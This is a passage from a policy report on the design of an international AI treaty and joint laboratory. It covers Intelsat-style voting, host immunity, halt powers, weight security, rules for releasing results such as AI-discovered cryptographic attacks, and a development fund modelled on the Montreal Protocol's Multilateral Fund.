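The Intelsat rule limits a member to 40% of the votes, so the ten points of the American 50% share above that limit are divided equally among the other nine members. The United States and China could reach the two thirds needed to pass a budget with the support of any two other members. The United States could block a budget alone, but China could not.

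But Intelsat's second route, approval by all governors but three, would change the result in this example. Intelsat's drafters aimed for about 20 governors, so the route required about 17 votes. With ten governors it would require only seven, so the eight smaller states could again outvote the two that pay most. On a board of five, any two governors could approve a decision. A drafter should copy the proportion, about 85%, instead of the number. Nine of the ten governors would then have to agree, so the United States and China could together block approval by this route, but neither could do so alone.

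### A draft that gives the United States a majority

Forethought has drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", a work in progress that it expects to be wrong in many details. The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founders would share 15%: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states and companies could buy 23%, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that refrain from unauthorised training above 10²⁷ FLOP.

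A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Forethought defends this as necessary to secure American participation. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes. In Forethought's summary, two thirds of the founders must also agree, but the draft treaty text omits this condition. Until the remaining 23% of equity is sold, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points issued, or 67.5%. Under the treaty text, it could then make even major decisions alone if votes count only issued equity. The draft omits Intelsat's 40% limit, which would have prevented this.

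Forethought encourages China to join, though not as a founder. China could buy equity and votes but would have no veto and no control over the emergency switches. Those terms may suit a coalition of American allies, but they give China little reason to join, even though its restraint is the most important to the treaty besides that of the United States.

### Where to put the machines

A laboratory's host state can send police or soldiers into the building, regardless of its voting rights. International organisations protect themselves with legal immunity. CERN's premises are inviolable, and courts have no jurisdiction over the organisation or its personnel, according to CERN (2017). But CERN's convention grants no specific immunity and leaves the matter to later agreements with each state. ITER's drafters were more careful and barred its council from holding its first session until every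 party had confirmed that the immunities were in effect. An AI laboratory should likewise install no chips until its host has put the immunities into law.

An international laboratory can have immunity and still be subject to some of the host's laws. ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, licensing and the environment, and its council needs the host party's agreement on these matters. The host of an AI laboratory would want similar powers over fire, electrical and perhaps AI safety. The treaty should list these powers, because the host could otherwise use a safety order to shut out the other members.

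Legal immunity would not stop a government that thought the laboratory was about to produce a decisive weapon. Forethought therefore proposes putting half the machines in the United States and half in other founding states. The leaders of every founding state would have a switch that could turn the machines off. Each founding state would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would take two thirds of the founding states.

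Each measure has a weakness. Engineers with physical control of a building might disconnect its switch. Encryption protects a stored model, but a model normally has to be decrypted on the chips that run it, so a host that seized a working machine might still get the weights. Splitting the chips makes it harder to train one large model on all of them. Even so, the arrangement would make a seizure slower and easier to notice, and a host that expected to gain only half the chips would have less reason to attempt one.

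A small neutral country would look less threatening as a host but might not have enough electricity. The laboratory priced above would use about 13 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a fifth of Switzerland's electricity consumption.

### Staff and suppliers

CERN and ITER forbid their staff to take instructions from any government, and forbid governments to try to give them any. ITER also accepts staff on loan from members and tries to distribute posts in line with contributions, which gives governments visible jobs to show for their money. Staff on loan are a risk for an AI laboratory, because they expect to go home and their careers may depend on the ministry that sent them. Intelsat hired for integrity, competency and efficiency, without national quotas, and this standard suits the sensitive posts better.

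The laboratory also has to decide whom to trust with the weights. American and Chinese officials would not accept each other's security clearances. Each applicant's home state could do a first background check, and a panel from several other members could do a second. Only people who handle weights or secret training methods would need both checks, perhaps 100 of the 2,000 staff. Forethought worries that the best researchers may not want to work for a government project or accept strict security. If so, an exemption from national income tax like CERN's would help with recruitment, though probably less than interesting work and enough computing power would.

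Intelsat required open international tenders and chose suppliers offering the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. Between equally good bids, it favoured the one that would encourage worldwide competition. An AI laboratory would find few bidders for the best chips, so tenders would be more useful for buildings, power equipment and networking. A long-term chip order from several governments might get a better price and earlier delivery.

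Intelsat also had to deal with the fact that only one company, the American Communications Satellite Corporation, knew how to run its system. Under the 1971 agreement, that company would manage the system for six years after the agreement took effect. Intelsat's own director-general had to take office at least a year before the contract ended. A joint AI laboratory could hire an existing developer in the same way, as Forethought proposes. Six years is far too long in AI, and a two-year contract would have to require the company to train its successors.

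### Who may order a halt

A voting rule that works for budgets is too slow to stop a training run that starts to go wrong. The director and the head of safety should each be able to stop a run at once, without asking the council. Members need a similar power in case they distrust both officials. Forethought's proposal gives this power to each of the nine founding governments, so any one of them could stop the work, and so could a hacker who gained control of one switch.

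At $14 billion a year, a week's halt wastes about $270 million of capacity, which is expensive but affordable. The greater danger is that a member might abuse the power to halt runs, especially if it has its own developers outside the laboratory and wants them to catch up. A drafter could let any two members order a halt of up to 14 days and require a majority of the council to extend it. If the safety staff ordered the halt, the run should stay stopped until two thirds of the council vote to resume it, so that the council can't simply wait for a warning to expire.

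### Open membership and the security of weights

RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
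| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

According to Belfield, no company had reached SL3 on RAND's security scale in September 2024. Developers have since improved their security. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not states that target the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic was describing its own aims, not reporting an outside rating on that scale. The protections still fell well short of SL5, the level a laboratory would need if it held the best models in the world.

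Belfield expects companies to need help from their national intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels of security. A joint laboratory would have to choose which country's agency to ask, and the agency that designs the security system may know how to get past it. Members could instead have one state build each part of the system and another inspect it, but they would have to show each other some of their methods.

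Each new member makes theft of the model weights more likely. If every state whose citizens can reach the weights adds an independent 1% chance of theft each year, the annual risk is 4.9% with five such states, 9.6% with ten and 39.5% with fifty. These figures are invented, and good controls could make the increase much smaller. But a laboratory that admits every state and gives them all access would find it very hard to keep its weights secret.

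Intelsat could be open because its members could not copy a satellite by using it, and CERN can be open because it has little to keep secret. An AI laboratory has more to protect, so it has to separate membership from access. CERN's convention offers a way to do this, since members choose which programmes to join and generally pay for and vote on only those. A joint AI laboratory could open its safety research, computing time and hosted models to every party. A second programme, for training frontier models, would admit only states that pay a much larger share and accept the security rules.

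This creates two classes of member, which developing countries would resent for good reason. One remedy is to let all members vote on what the models are for and how the laboratory distributes access, since those decisions do not require anyone to see the weights. Another is to recruit from every member state for sensitive posts, so that a Kenyan engineer who passes both checks can work on frontier models even if Kenya has not joined the second programme. The laboratory still could not let members inspect everything they pay for, and some governments would refuse to join on those terms.

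### When a member leaves

The three organisations differ most on how easily a member can leave. Intelsat members could leave three months after giving notice, which suited a business. Taiwan's government gave notice in September 1976 and had left by December, and the People's Republic of China joined the following August. At CERN and ITER, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice, so leaving takes between one and two years.

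A long notice period for withdrawal protects an AI laboratory's budget but gives a departing state time to copy weights and secret methods. Under Intelsat's agreement, a member lost its votes and its seat as soon as it gave notice, but it still had to pay for commitments the organisation had already made. An AI laboratory could similarly end a state's access to weights and secret methods on the day it gives notice, and keep collecting its contributions for two years.

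When a state withdraws, the machines are easy to divide if they are outside its territory. The laboratory keeps them and pays the state what they are still worth. A state that had paid $2 billion for chips with a four-year life would get $500 million back if it left after three years. If the chips are on the departing state's territory, it could simply keep them. ITER avoids this by denying its host the right to withdraw. An AI treaty could do the same, or let a host leave only after inspectors have watched the laboratory remove or disable the chips.

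Withdrawal is harder to manage for models, because nobody can prove that a departing state has deleted every copy. If each member held only part of an encrypted model, the laboratory could encrypt the weights again and give new parts to the remaining members. The departing state's old part would be useless unless enough other states had kept their old parts and were willing to help. Encrypting the weights again would not stop the departing state from using the training methods its engineers had learned.

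## Deciding who owns and may use the laboratory's results

A member's share in a joint laboratory is worth only as much as the member's right to use the results. A single rule on that right would fail because a frontier laboratory produces at least six kinds of results.

| Result | Reason to publish | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone could study and adapt the model | Nobody can recall them |
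| Code | Others can check and reuse it | Some of it helps others train large models |
| Training data | Others can look for errors and missing languages | Much of it may be private or belong to other people |
| Safety methods | They protect most when every developer uses them | A few also make models more capable |
| Evaluation results | Users learn what a model does badly | Attackers learn it too, and developers can train on the test questions |
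| Discoveries made with models | A new drug could help everyone | A way to break encryption could harm everyone |

Drafters can set the rule for model weights before the laboratory opens. Nobody knows in advance what the laboratory will discover, so discoveries need a procedure for deciding who owns and may use them.

### What existing laboratories do

CERN's convention has the simplest rule. The organisation does no work "for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A member state may withhold its own information for security reasons, but the convention has no such exception for CERN's results. This rule suits particle physics, but an AI laboratory under the same text would arguably have to publish its model weights.

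The ban on military work also conflicts with the duty to publish, since anyone can put a published result to military use. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* notes that a contract can prohibit such use but publication cannot. CERN therefore normally keeps ownership of its technologies and licenses them. CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) rules out transfers for military applications, favours open-source software, and puts dissemination ahead of revenue when the two conflict. It also gives preference to companies in member states, so members benefit beyond having access to the physics results, which are free to all.

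The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, goes further by declaring that its results can be used only for peaceful purposes (*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, 2025). That is hard to enforce against someone who has only read a paper. The European Space Agency's default is the opposite of CERN's. It keeps a pool of knowledge to support European industry, and its Council can decide to release particular information to the whole world (ESA, 2023). This default is more useful for a treaty that needs inducements, because the members decide what to give away.

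ITER has the most detailed rules. The annex to its agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, separates "background" intellectual property, which members develop before or outside the project, from "generated" property, which they create through it. A member, its contractor or ITER itself can own the generated property it creates, and the others get rights to use it.

| | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion |
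|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free, irrevocable licence for every member | Licence on terms at least as good as third parties get |
| Background that the reactor needs | Free, irrevocable licence for every member | Best efforts to license it or supply the part on reasonable terms |
| Background trade secrets that the reactor needs | Free for ITER itself; members may have to pay | The same best efforts |

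Licences to companies in non-member states follow rules that the ITER council must adopt unanimously.

Three of ITER's licensing rules would cause trouble in an AI laboratory. ITER can distinguish research from commercial use, but a general-purpose model serves both with the same weights. ITER's members may also pass their free research licences on to institutes at home. Applying that rule to model weights would put copies in hundreds of universities. Finally, ITER's licences remain valid after a member withdraws, which is fair for a patented magnet but would entitle a state leaving an AI treaty to keep the model.

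The division between background and generated property is still worth copying, because AI companies will not contribute anything without it. But the treaty has to specify which category a model falls into if the laboratory builds it from a company's weights. Suppose a company contributes a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the laboratory trains it for another 10²⁵. The laboratory has done about 9% of the computation, yet the improved model may be the only version anyone wants. A drafter could classify the improved model as generated property and entitle the company to a royalty.

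### Sharing gains without tracing them

The 2023 high seas treaty, in force since January 2026, deals with gains from the genetic material of organisms in international waters, which nobody owns. It separates access from payment. Researchers must put samples and genetic data in publicly accessible collections and databases, while developed countries pay into a common fund. Until the parties agree on another method, such as a percentage of sales, each developed party pays 50% of its assessed contribution to the treaty's budget, on top of the contribution itself.

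An AI treaty could use the same kind of flat payment for discoveries. It would take lawyers years to prove that a drug on sale in 2038 came from a suggestion a laboratory's model made in 2028, and a flat payment makes that proof unnecessary. But because the payment depends on the size of the treaty's budget, it stays small even if the discoveries turn out to be very valuable.

### What patents, copyright and trade secrets cover

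Trade secret law fits model weights best. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology. But the protection ends when the owner publishes the information, doesn't stop others from making the same discovery independently, and is of little use against a foreign government.

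Copyright protects human expression, so it covers the laboratory's code to the extent that people wrote it. It may not cover the model's weights, because a training program computes them. A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The case concerned a picture, and whether copyright covers weights remains unsettled.

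Weights may also contain other people's work. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A laboratory that sent similar weights to both countries might infringe copyright in only one. The treaty would have to give the laboratory its own copyright exception for training data, or money to pay the copyright owners.

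Patents suit a new battery material much better than they suit model weights, because the owner must publish the invention in return for about 20 years of exclusive rights. However, American, British and European patent law all require a human inventor. Under November 2025 guidance from the US patent office, AI counts as a tool, and inventorship depends on whether a person conceived the invention. If a scientist asks the laboratory's AI agents for a better antibiotic and they design it alone, there may be no inventor and therefore no patent. An ITER-style patent licence would then have nothing to cover, and the laboratory could only publish the formula or keep it secret.

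So the treaty should create members' rights and duties directly rather than rely on ownership. Companies already use contracts to protect results that ownership doesn't cover. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that extracted results from their models in breach of their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A treaty can go further than these contracts, which bind only the customers who accepted them, and oblige every state party to punish copying on its territory.

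### Five ways to release a result

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a result is worth $100 million a year for five years to any country able to use it. The last column shows how much more a member gains than an outsider over that time.

| Rule | Whom it induces to join | Member's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Nobody, because outsiders get the same | $0 |
| Free licence for members only | States whose companies or institutes can use the result | $500 million |
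| Free for members, $60 million a year for outsiders | The same states, but with less pressure on rich ones | $300 million, plus a share of the fees |
| Members at once, everyone else a year later if tests find it safe | States that value a head start | $100 million |
| Secrecy | Only states allowed to see and use the result | $0 for all the others |

Open publication may be the right choice, even though it gives states no reason to join. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect that spreading AI's benefits will require several approaches, including open publication, free services and provision by states.

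If states outside the treaty can buy licences, a rich state can use the laboratory's results without accepting limits on its own AI. A state that would lose $70 million a year under those limits would do better to stay out and pay the $60 million licence fee. Drafters can set a higher fee or allow sales only to outside states that follow the treaty's rules, as the Montreal Protocol does for trade. Even a free licence is nearly worthless to a state with no companies or institutes able to use the result, and a finished tool would be worth much more to it.

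Secrecy lasts only until somebody else makes the same discovery. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn independently invented an instrument like the Chamberlens' secret forceps and published it in 1723, and forceps became standard practice within a decade. With several AI developers working on the same problems, a secret may last only months.

A sensible treaty would use most of these rules. The laboratory would publish safety methods that don't also make models more capable, and all code except what helps with large training runs. Members could use its inventions for free, while non-members would have to pay or wait. It would publish summaries of its evaluations but keep the test questions secret. It would not license its strongest weights to anyone, because members can get most of their value through hosted access.

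### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

None of these rules covers what AI developers found in cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could publish. Outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running its code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind much post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) explains that the new quantum attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems.

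Other findings stayed secret. On 2 December US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (quoted in Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*). Paoletto (2026) notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also protects American ones, did not specify which systems. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access and withheld their methods.

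All these results belong to the same field, and Anthropic had a part in each. A clause that sorts results by subject would therefore have treated them alike, even though systems in use depended on the broken mathematics in only some cases.

Under CERN's rule, the attack would have been published before banks could replace their software. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to take until the first half of 2027 to move their systems to safer encryption. A free licence for members would give the attack to every member's intelligence services. If the attack were kept completely secret, the owners of vulnerable systems would have no reason to hurry to secure them.

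Governments may also want to control the research itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI code-breaking work at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The agency was also considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require researchers to have security clearances. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when". Goldwasser, a cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery, because other countries can find the same mathematics.

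Goldwasser's distinction seems right for a joint laboratory, whose members would lose the warning if the research stopped. An NSA-style first look would be unacceptable there, because neither China nor the United States would join a laboratory that showed its discoveries to the other country's code-breakers first.

### One discovery under two clauses

Suppose the laboratory finds a practical attack on an encryption method that 1,000 critical systems use, such as payment networks and power grids. Clause A follows CERN and requires the laboratory to publish all results within three months. Clause B has four parts:

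1. A panel of cryptographers from at least three members, including rivals, shall assess any result that could endanger systems in use.
2. Within one month, the laboratory shall tell every state, party or not, which systems are affected and what should replace them, without revealing the method.
3. No member may obtain the method or use it for intelligence or military purposes.
4. The laboratory shall publish the method after twelve months, unless two thirds of the members agree to a single delay of six months.

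Suppose operators replace 100 systems a month once they are warned, and attackers need two months to turn a published method into a working attack. Under Clause A, operators are first warned when the method is published. Attackers have a working attack in month 5, when 800 systems are still vulnerable, and operators replace the last one in month 13. The table shows exposure in system-months, where one system-month is one system exposed to a working attack for one month.

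| | Clause A | Clause A plus a warning in month 1 | Clause B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else finds the attack | 3,200 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Criminals develop it themselves by month 6 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 1,250 |

The early warning alone removes almost half the exposure. Withholding the method removes the rest if the method stays secret, and still helps if it stays secret only until month 6. The warning also has a downside. Reuters reported that the 2 December announcement, although it gave no technical details, set off a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

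Clause B gives states little reason to join, because outsiders get the same warning. Reserving the warning for members would give them more reason, but it would leave hospitals in other countries exposed, along with members' banks that deal with those countries. A drafter could instead reserve benefits that are less dangerous to withhold, such as seats on the panel and engineers to help replace old systems.

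The third paragraph is the hardest to enforce, since a panel member could secretly take the method home. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that American intelligence officials already fear Chinese theft of the companies' work. The laboratory could reduce the number of people who need to see the method by demonstrating the attack on a test key. A government that doubted the attack would create the key and give the laboratory only the public half. If the laboratory returned the secret half, the government would know that the attack worked without learning how. This test works only for a practical attack. Experts would still have to read the mathematics if a weakness only made a code somewhat easier to break.

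## Designing a fund for AI development

Free access and research results are of little use to a government that can't pay for engineers, training or a reliable connection. A treaty that limits AI could set up a common fund to pay for these. The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which since 1991 has paid developing countries' costs of phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

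### How the Multilateral Fund works

The central rule, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, requires the parties to set up a mechanism that "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries in complying with the protocol. An incremental cost is the extra cost a state bears because it complies. The word "agreed" protects donors, because the parties together decide which kinds of cost count. The money must be additional to existing aid, and a country can't claim any part of a cost that another body pays. The Fund also needs a country's consent before spending money there.

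Recipients are developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person when the protocol took effect for them, or at any time before 1999. They also got more time to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of the chemicals. Developed countries had to stop by 1996, while developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in refrigerators but warm the climate. Most developing countries had to freeze HFC use in 2024, while India and nine other hot countries have until 2028.

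This delay would be dangerous for a compute threshold, because a single training run during the grace period could produce a model the treaty is meant to prevent. A refrigerator factory that runs for ten more years adds a little to the damage. A delay would better suit lesser duties, such as registering small clusters of chips or starting to pay into the fund.

A fourteen-member committee runs the Multilateral Fund, with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, the chair alternates between the two groups each year. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. With everyone present, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group, so four donors or four recipients can block a project. The Ozone Secretariat's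 *Executive Committee* explains that the rule keeps either group from dominating.

An AI fund could copy the committee but would need a different list of recipients. China counts as a developing country under the protocol and sat on the recipients' side in 2025. Because China has frontier developers, it could hardly sit on that side in a fund meant to compensate states that have none.

### How the Fund prices a cost

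The parties' list of incremental costs covers converting factories, buying patents and designs, training staff, importing substitutes and retiring equipment early. The committee then limits funding per kilogram of HFCs. Multilateral Fund (2025), its yearly report to the parties, gives a limit of $13.76 for makers of household refrigerators and $9.00 for makers of polyurethane foam. A refrigerator factory that uses 50 tonnes a year could therefore get at most $688,000. Small firms get 32% or 40% more, depending on the sector.

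For countries that use few HFCs, the committee mostly skips this calculation and pays by bracket. A country that uses less than 15 tonnes a year to service cooling equipment gets $135,000, and one that uses between 300 and 360 tonnes gets $360,000. In return, the country must commit to cutting its use by at least 10% without asking for more money.

The Fund can pay compensation for lost profits and displaced workers when a chemical plant closes. To stop countries from building plants in order to be paid for closing them, it counts only capacity that existed by a cut-off date, which is 1 January 2020 for most countries.

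### What donors promised and what followed

Donors to the Multilateral Fund negotiate a new budget every three years, after an expert panel estimates how much money is needed. They split the cost according to the UN scale of assessments, which sets each country's share of the UN budget mainly by national income, and no donor pays more than 22%. Figures in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) add up to about $5.2 billion in new money for 1991 to 2026.

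The panel gives $240 million for the Multilateral Fund's first three years, while the fund's website gives $160 million. The difference is the additional $80 million that donors had promised if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992.

Donors seem to have paid most of what they promised. By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 144 countries, about 87% of the new money promised for the years up to then. This is only a rough guide to the payment rate, because approvals also draw on interest and some of the money paid in was still unspent.

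The latest negotiation went less well for recipients. The panel estimated between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In Kigali that November, the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports. New money falls to $120 million a year, from the $175.2 million a year agreed for 2024 to 2026. Many delegates said the total did not match their needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

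Donors had an argument too, because the Fund had not been spending all its money. In 2025 it approved $138 million for 286 projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025). A third of its three-year budget would have been $322 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) called such underspending a missed opportunity. An AI fund would probably underspend at first too, since countries that lack AI engineers also lack people who can plan AI projects.

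Even so, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Almost all of them have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and HFC use and production in developing countries began to fall in 2023. The Fund has approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million each. The Fund isn't the only reason for this progress, because the protocol also restricts trade with countries that haven't joined and industry had found substitutes for most of the chemicals.

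### The price of a model nobody trains

No one can get a quotation for a frontier model that a treaty stops a country from building, as a factory owner could for a new production line. Suppose a middle power claims that its developers had a 30% chance of building a model that would earn $10 billion, which makes its expected loss $3 billion. If the fund's auditors put the chance at 3%, the expected loss falls to $300 million. Neither estimate can ever be checked, because the model won't be trained.

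The rule would also send the money to the wrong states. In the earlier worked example, restraint cost the state with no developers 1, the middle power 8 and the frontier state 200. A fund that met those costs in full would pay 96% of its money to the frontier state, which would also be one of its main donors. Paying incremental costs suited the ozone treaty because developing countries had factories to convert, but most of them have no frontier AI programme to give up.

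Some costs of restraint can be priced. MIRI's draft would require parties to power off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. If a state switched off 10,000 two-year-old chips that had cost $31,000 each and would have lasted four years, it would lose about $155 million in hardware value. The ozone fund already pays for early retirement of equipment, so a drafter could use its wording. As with chemical plants, the clause should cover only chips installed before a cut-off date. It should also deduct from the payment whatever the state could still earn by selling the chips or moving them to a monitored site.

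### Three substitutes for incremental cost

A fund could cover only the costs of compliance and inspection, such as a chip register, a national office and any hardware the treaty makes useless. These costs are easy to audit. Repaying them removes one reason for a state to refuse the treaty, but it doesn't give the state a reason to join, because the state only gets back what it spent.

A fund could give each state a fixed allowance for computing power and training. The ozone fund's funding brackets for countries that use small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals are a precedent, though they still pay for a measured cut in a chemical. An AI allowance would be based on published figures for population and income, so nobody would have to guess what a country might have built. However, a state with nothing to give up would receive as much as one of similar population and income that abandons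 a promising project. A middle power would need something else, probably a share in the joint laboratory.

The third possibility is a share of AI revenue. If AI becomes enormously valuable, a fixed allowance will look too small within a few years, while 0.5% of sales would grow with the industry. But a revenue share would make budgets unpredictable and give recipients a stake in the growth the treaty restrains. A finance minister who depends on that money, for example, has a reason to vote for a higher compute threshold. Dennis and colleagues also list equity in AI companies as a way to share proceeds, which would create the same conflict of interest.

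It seems best for the fund to pay compliance costs in full and add a fixed allowance. A revenue share could top up the allowance in good years, as long as recipients never depend on it for staff or running costs.

### The AI funds proposed so far

In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund for AI that would collect money, computing time and other help from governments and companies for countries that lack these resources. In 2025 the Secretary-General submitted the options for voluntary funding that the Global Digital Compact had requested. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he was still appealing for the money, with a target of $3 billion.

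In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose "a voluntary trust fund or credit mechanism" as part of a wider framework for access to AI. They cite figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. They also note that the UN's regular budget provided no new money even for the Dialogue.

Summits have attracted larger sums, mostly for other purposes. In Paris in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, which supports AI in the public interest, with $400 million in pledges and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Around the New Delhi summit, Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. Microsoft will own much of what it builds and expects customers to pay for using it. Neither announcement entitles any government to a set sum or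 includes a request for restraint.

The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020 by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is a company's binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Signing it costs a company little, because such profits are unlikely and far off, and it may earn the company goodwill. Payments would start late, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on anything higher. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed about $120 billion.

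| Yearly profit | Payment |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion |

The clause is therefore insurance against an extreme concentration of wealth, and would be a poor way to pay for near-term needs such as training courses in 2028. A company that rich could also try to move its profits or fight the contract in court. Governments could require companies to sign the clause to get a licence to operate large clusters, so that competitors couldn't gain by refusing. But a treaty that holds back the most powerful AI also makes a windfall less likely, so states shouldn't accept restraint in exchange for the clause alone.

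### A basic package for 50 countries

The table shows the yearly cost of a package for one country. The figure for hosted access is the cost given earlier of an allowance for 50,000 public employees. The other figures are assumptions, and real costs would vary a lot between countries.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 50,000 employees at list prices | $9.0 million |
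| Training | 25,000 employees at $100 each | $2.5 million |
| Local engineers and language testers | 40 people at $50,000 each | $2.0 million |
| Computing power | 100 rented H100 chips at $2.50 an hour | $2.2 million |
| Connections and backup power | 1,000 schools and clinics at $3,000 each | $3.0 million |
| Compliance office and inspections | 10 staff at $50,000 each, plus $300,000 | $0.8 million |
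| Total | | $19.5 million |

Fifty such packages would cost $975 million a year, and a secretariat and audits would add $25 million. The $3 billion the UN wants would therefore last three years at $1 billion a year. Even 100 rented chips could reach MIRI's upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, so the cloud provider would have to keep a running total of the compute each country uses for training.

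The next table divides the cost by the UN scale for 2025 to 2027. In the last column, either the United States or China pays nothing, the other pays the maximum of 22%, and the remaining countries cover the difference in proportion to their shares.

| Payer | UN share | Yearly payment | If only one of the two largest pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | $220 million | $220 million or nothing |
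| China | 20.0% | $200 million | $220 million or nothing |
| Japan | 6.9% | $69 million | $93 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | $57 million | $77 million |
| Britain | 4.0% | $40 million | $54 million |
| France | 3.9% | $39 million | $52 million |
| Italy | 2.8% | $28 million | $38 million |
| Canada | 2.5% | $25 million | $34 million |
| All others | 32.2% | $322 million | $433 million |

If the recipients were all least developed countries, exempting them would hardly change these figures, because the UN scale caps each such country's share at 0.01%.

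These are small sums for the largest payers, but the total is more than eight times the new money the ozone fund will receive each year. Donors could reduce the total by requiring AI companies to supply access directly. Under the sample access clause, the fund would pay at most $2.25 million per country for access instead of $9 million, and its yearly budget would fall to about $660 million.

The package is also small for recipients, at about $1 per person a year in a country of 20 million. That would pay for a useful programme but would probably not lead to much restraint.

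### Assessed dues, pledges and levies

Voluntary pledges are the easiest kind of funding to agree on but the least reliable. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has a long record of saving lives. It sought $18 billion for 2027 to 2029 but had secured $11.3 billion, or 63% of its target, after its pledging summit in November 2025, according to Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact*. If the AI package raised the same share of its target, it would reach about 31 countries instead of 50.

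Assessed contributions create a debt, but a large debtor can ignore it. In January 2026 the UN Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse", according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. By early February the United States owed about $2.19 billion, plus $2.4 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Guyana Inquirer. A UN member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but this is a weak deterrent for a government that dislikes the organisation. The ozone fund also depends on American politics. E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* reports that cuts to international funding could hobble the treaty even if the United States stays in it.

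A levy avoids yearly fights over the budget because companies pay it under a standing law. A 1% levy would raise $1 billion from $100 billion of AI sales, or from about 3.2 million chips at $31,000 each. A chip levy is easier to collect because few companies make advanced chips, and it slightly discourages companies from building up computing power. But if the treaty also limited chip production, as MIRI's draft allows, the levy would raise less each time the parties tightened the limit. A sales levy would lose less revenue, though companies could hide AI revenue in the price of other software.

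Assessed contributions with a levy in reserve look more dependable than either alone. A clause could read:

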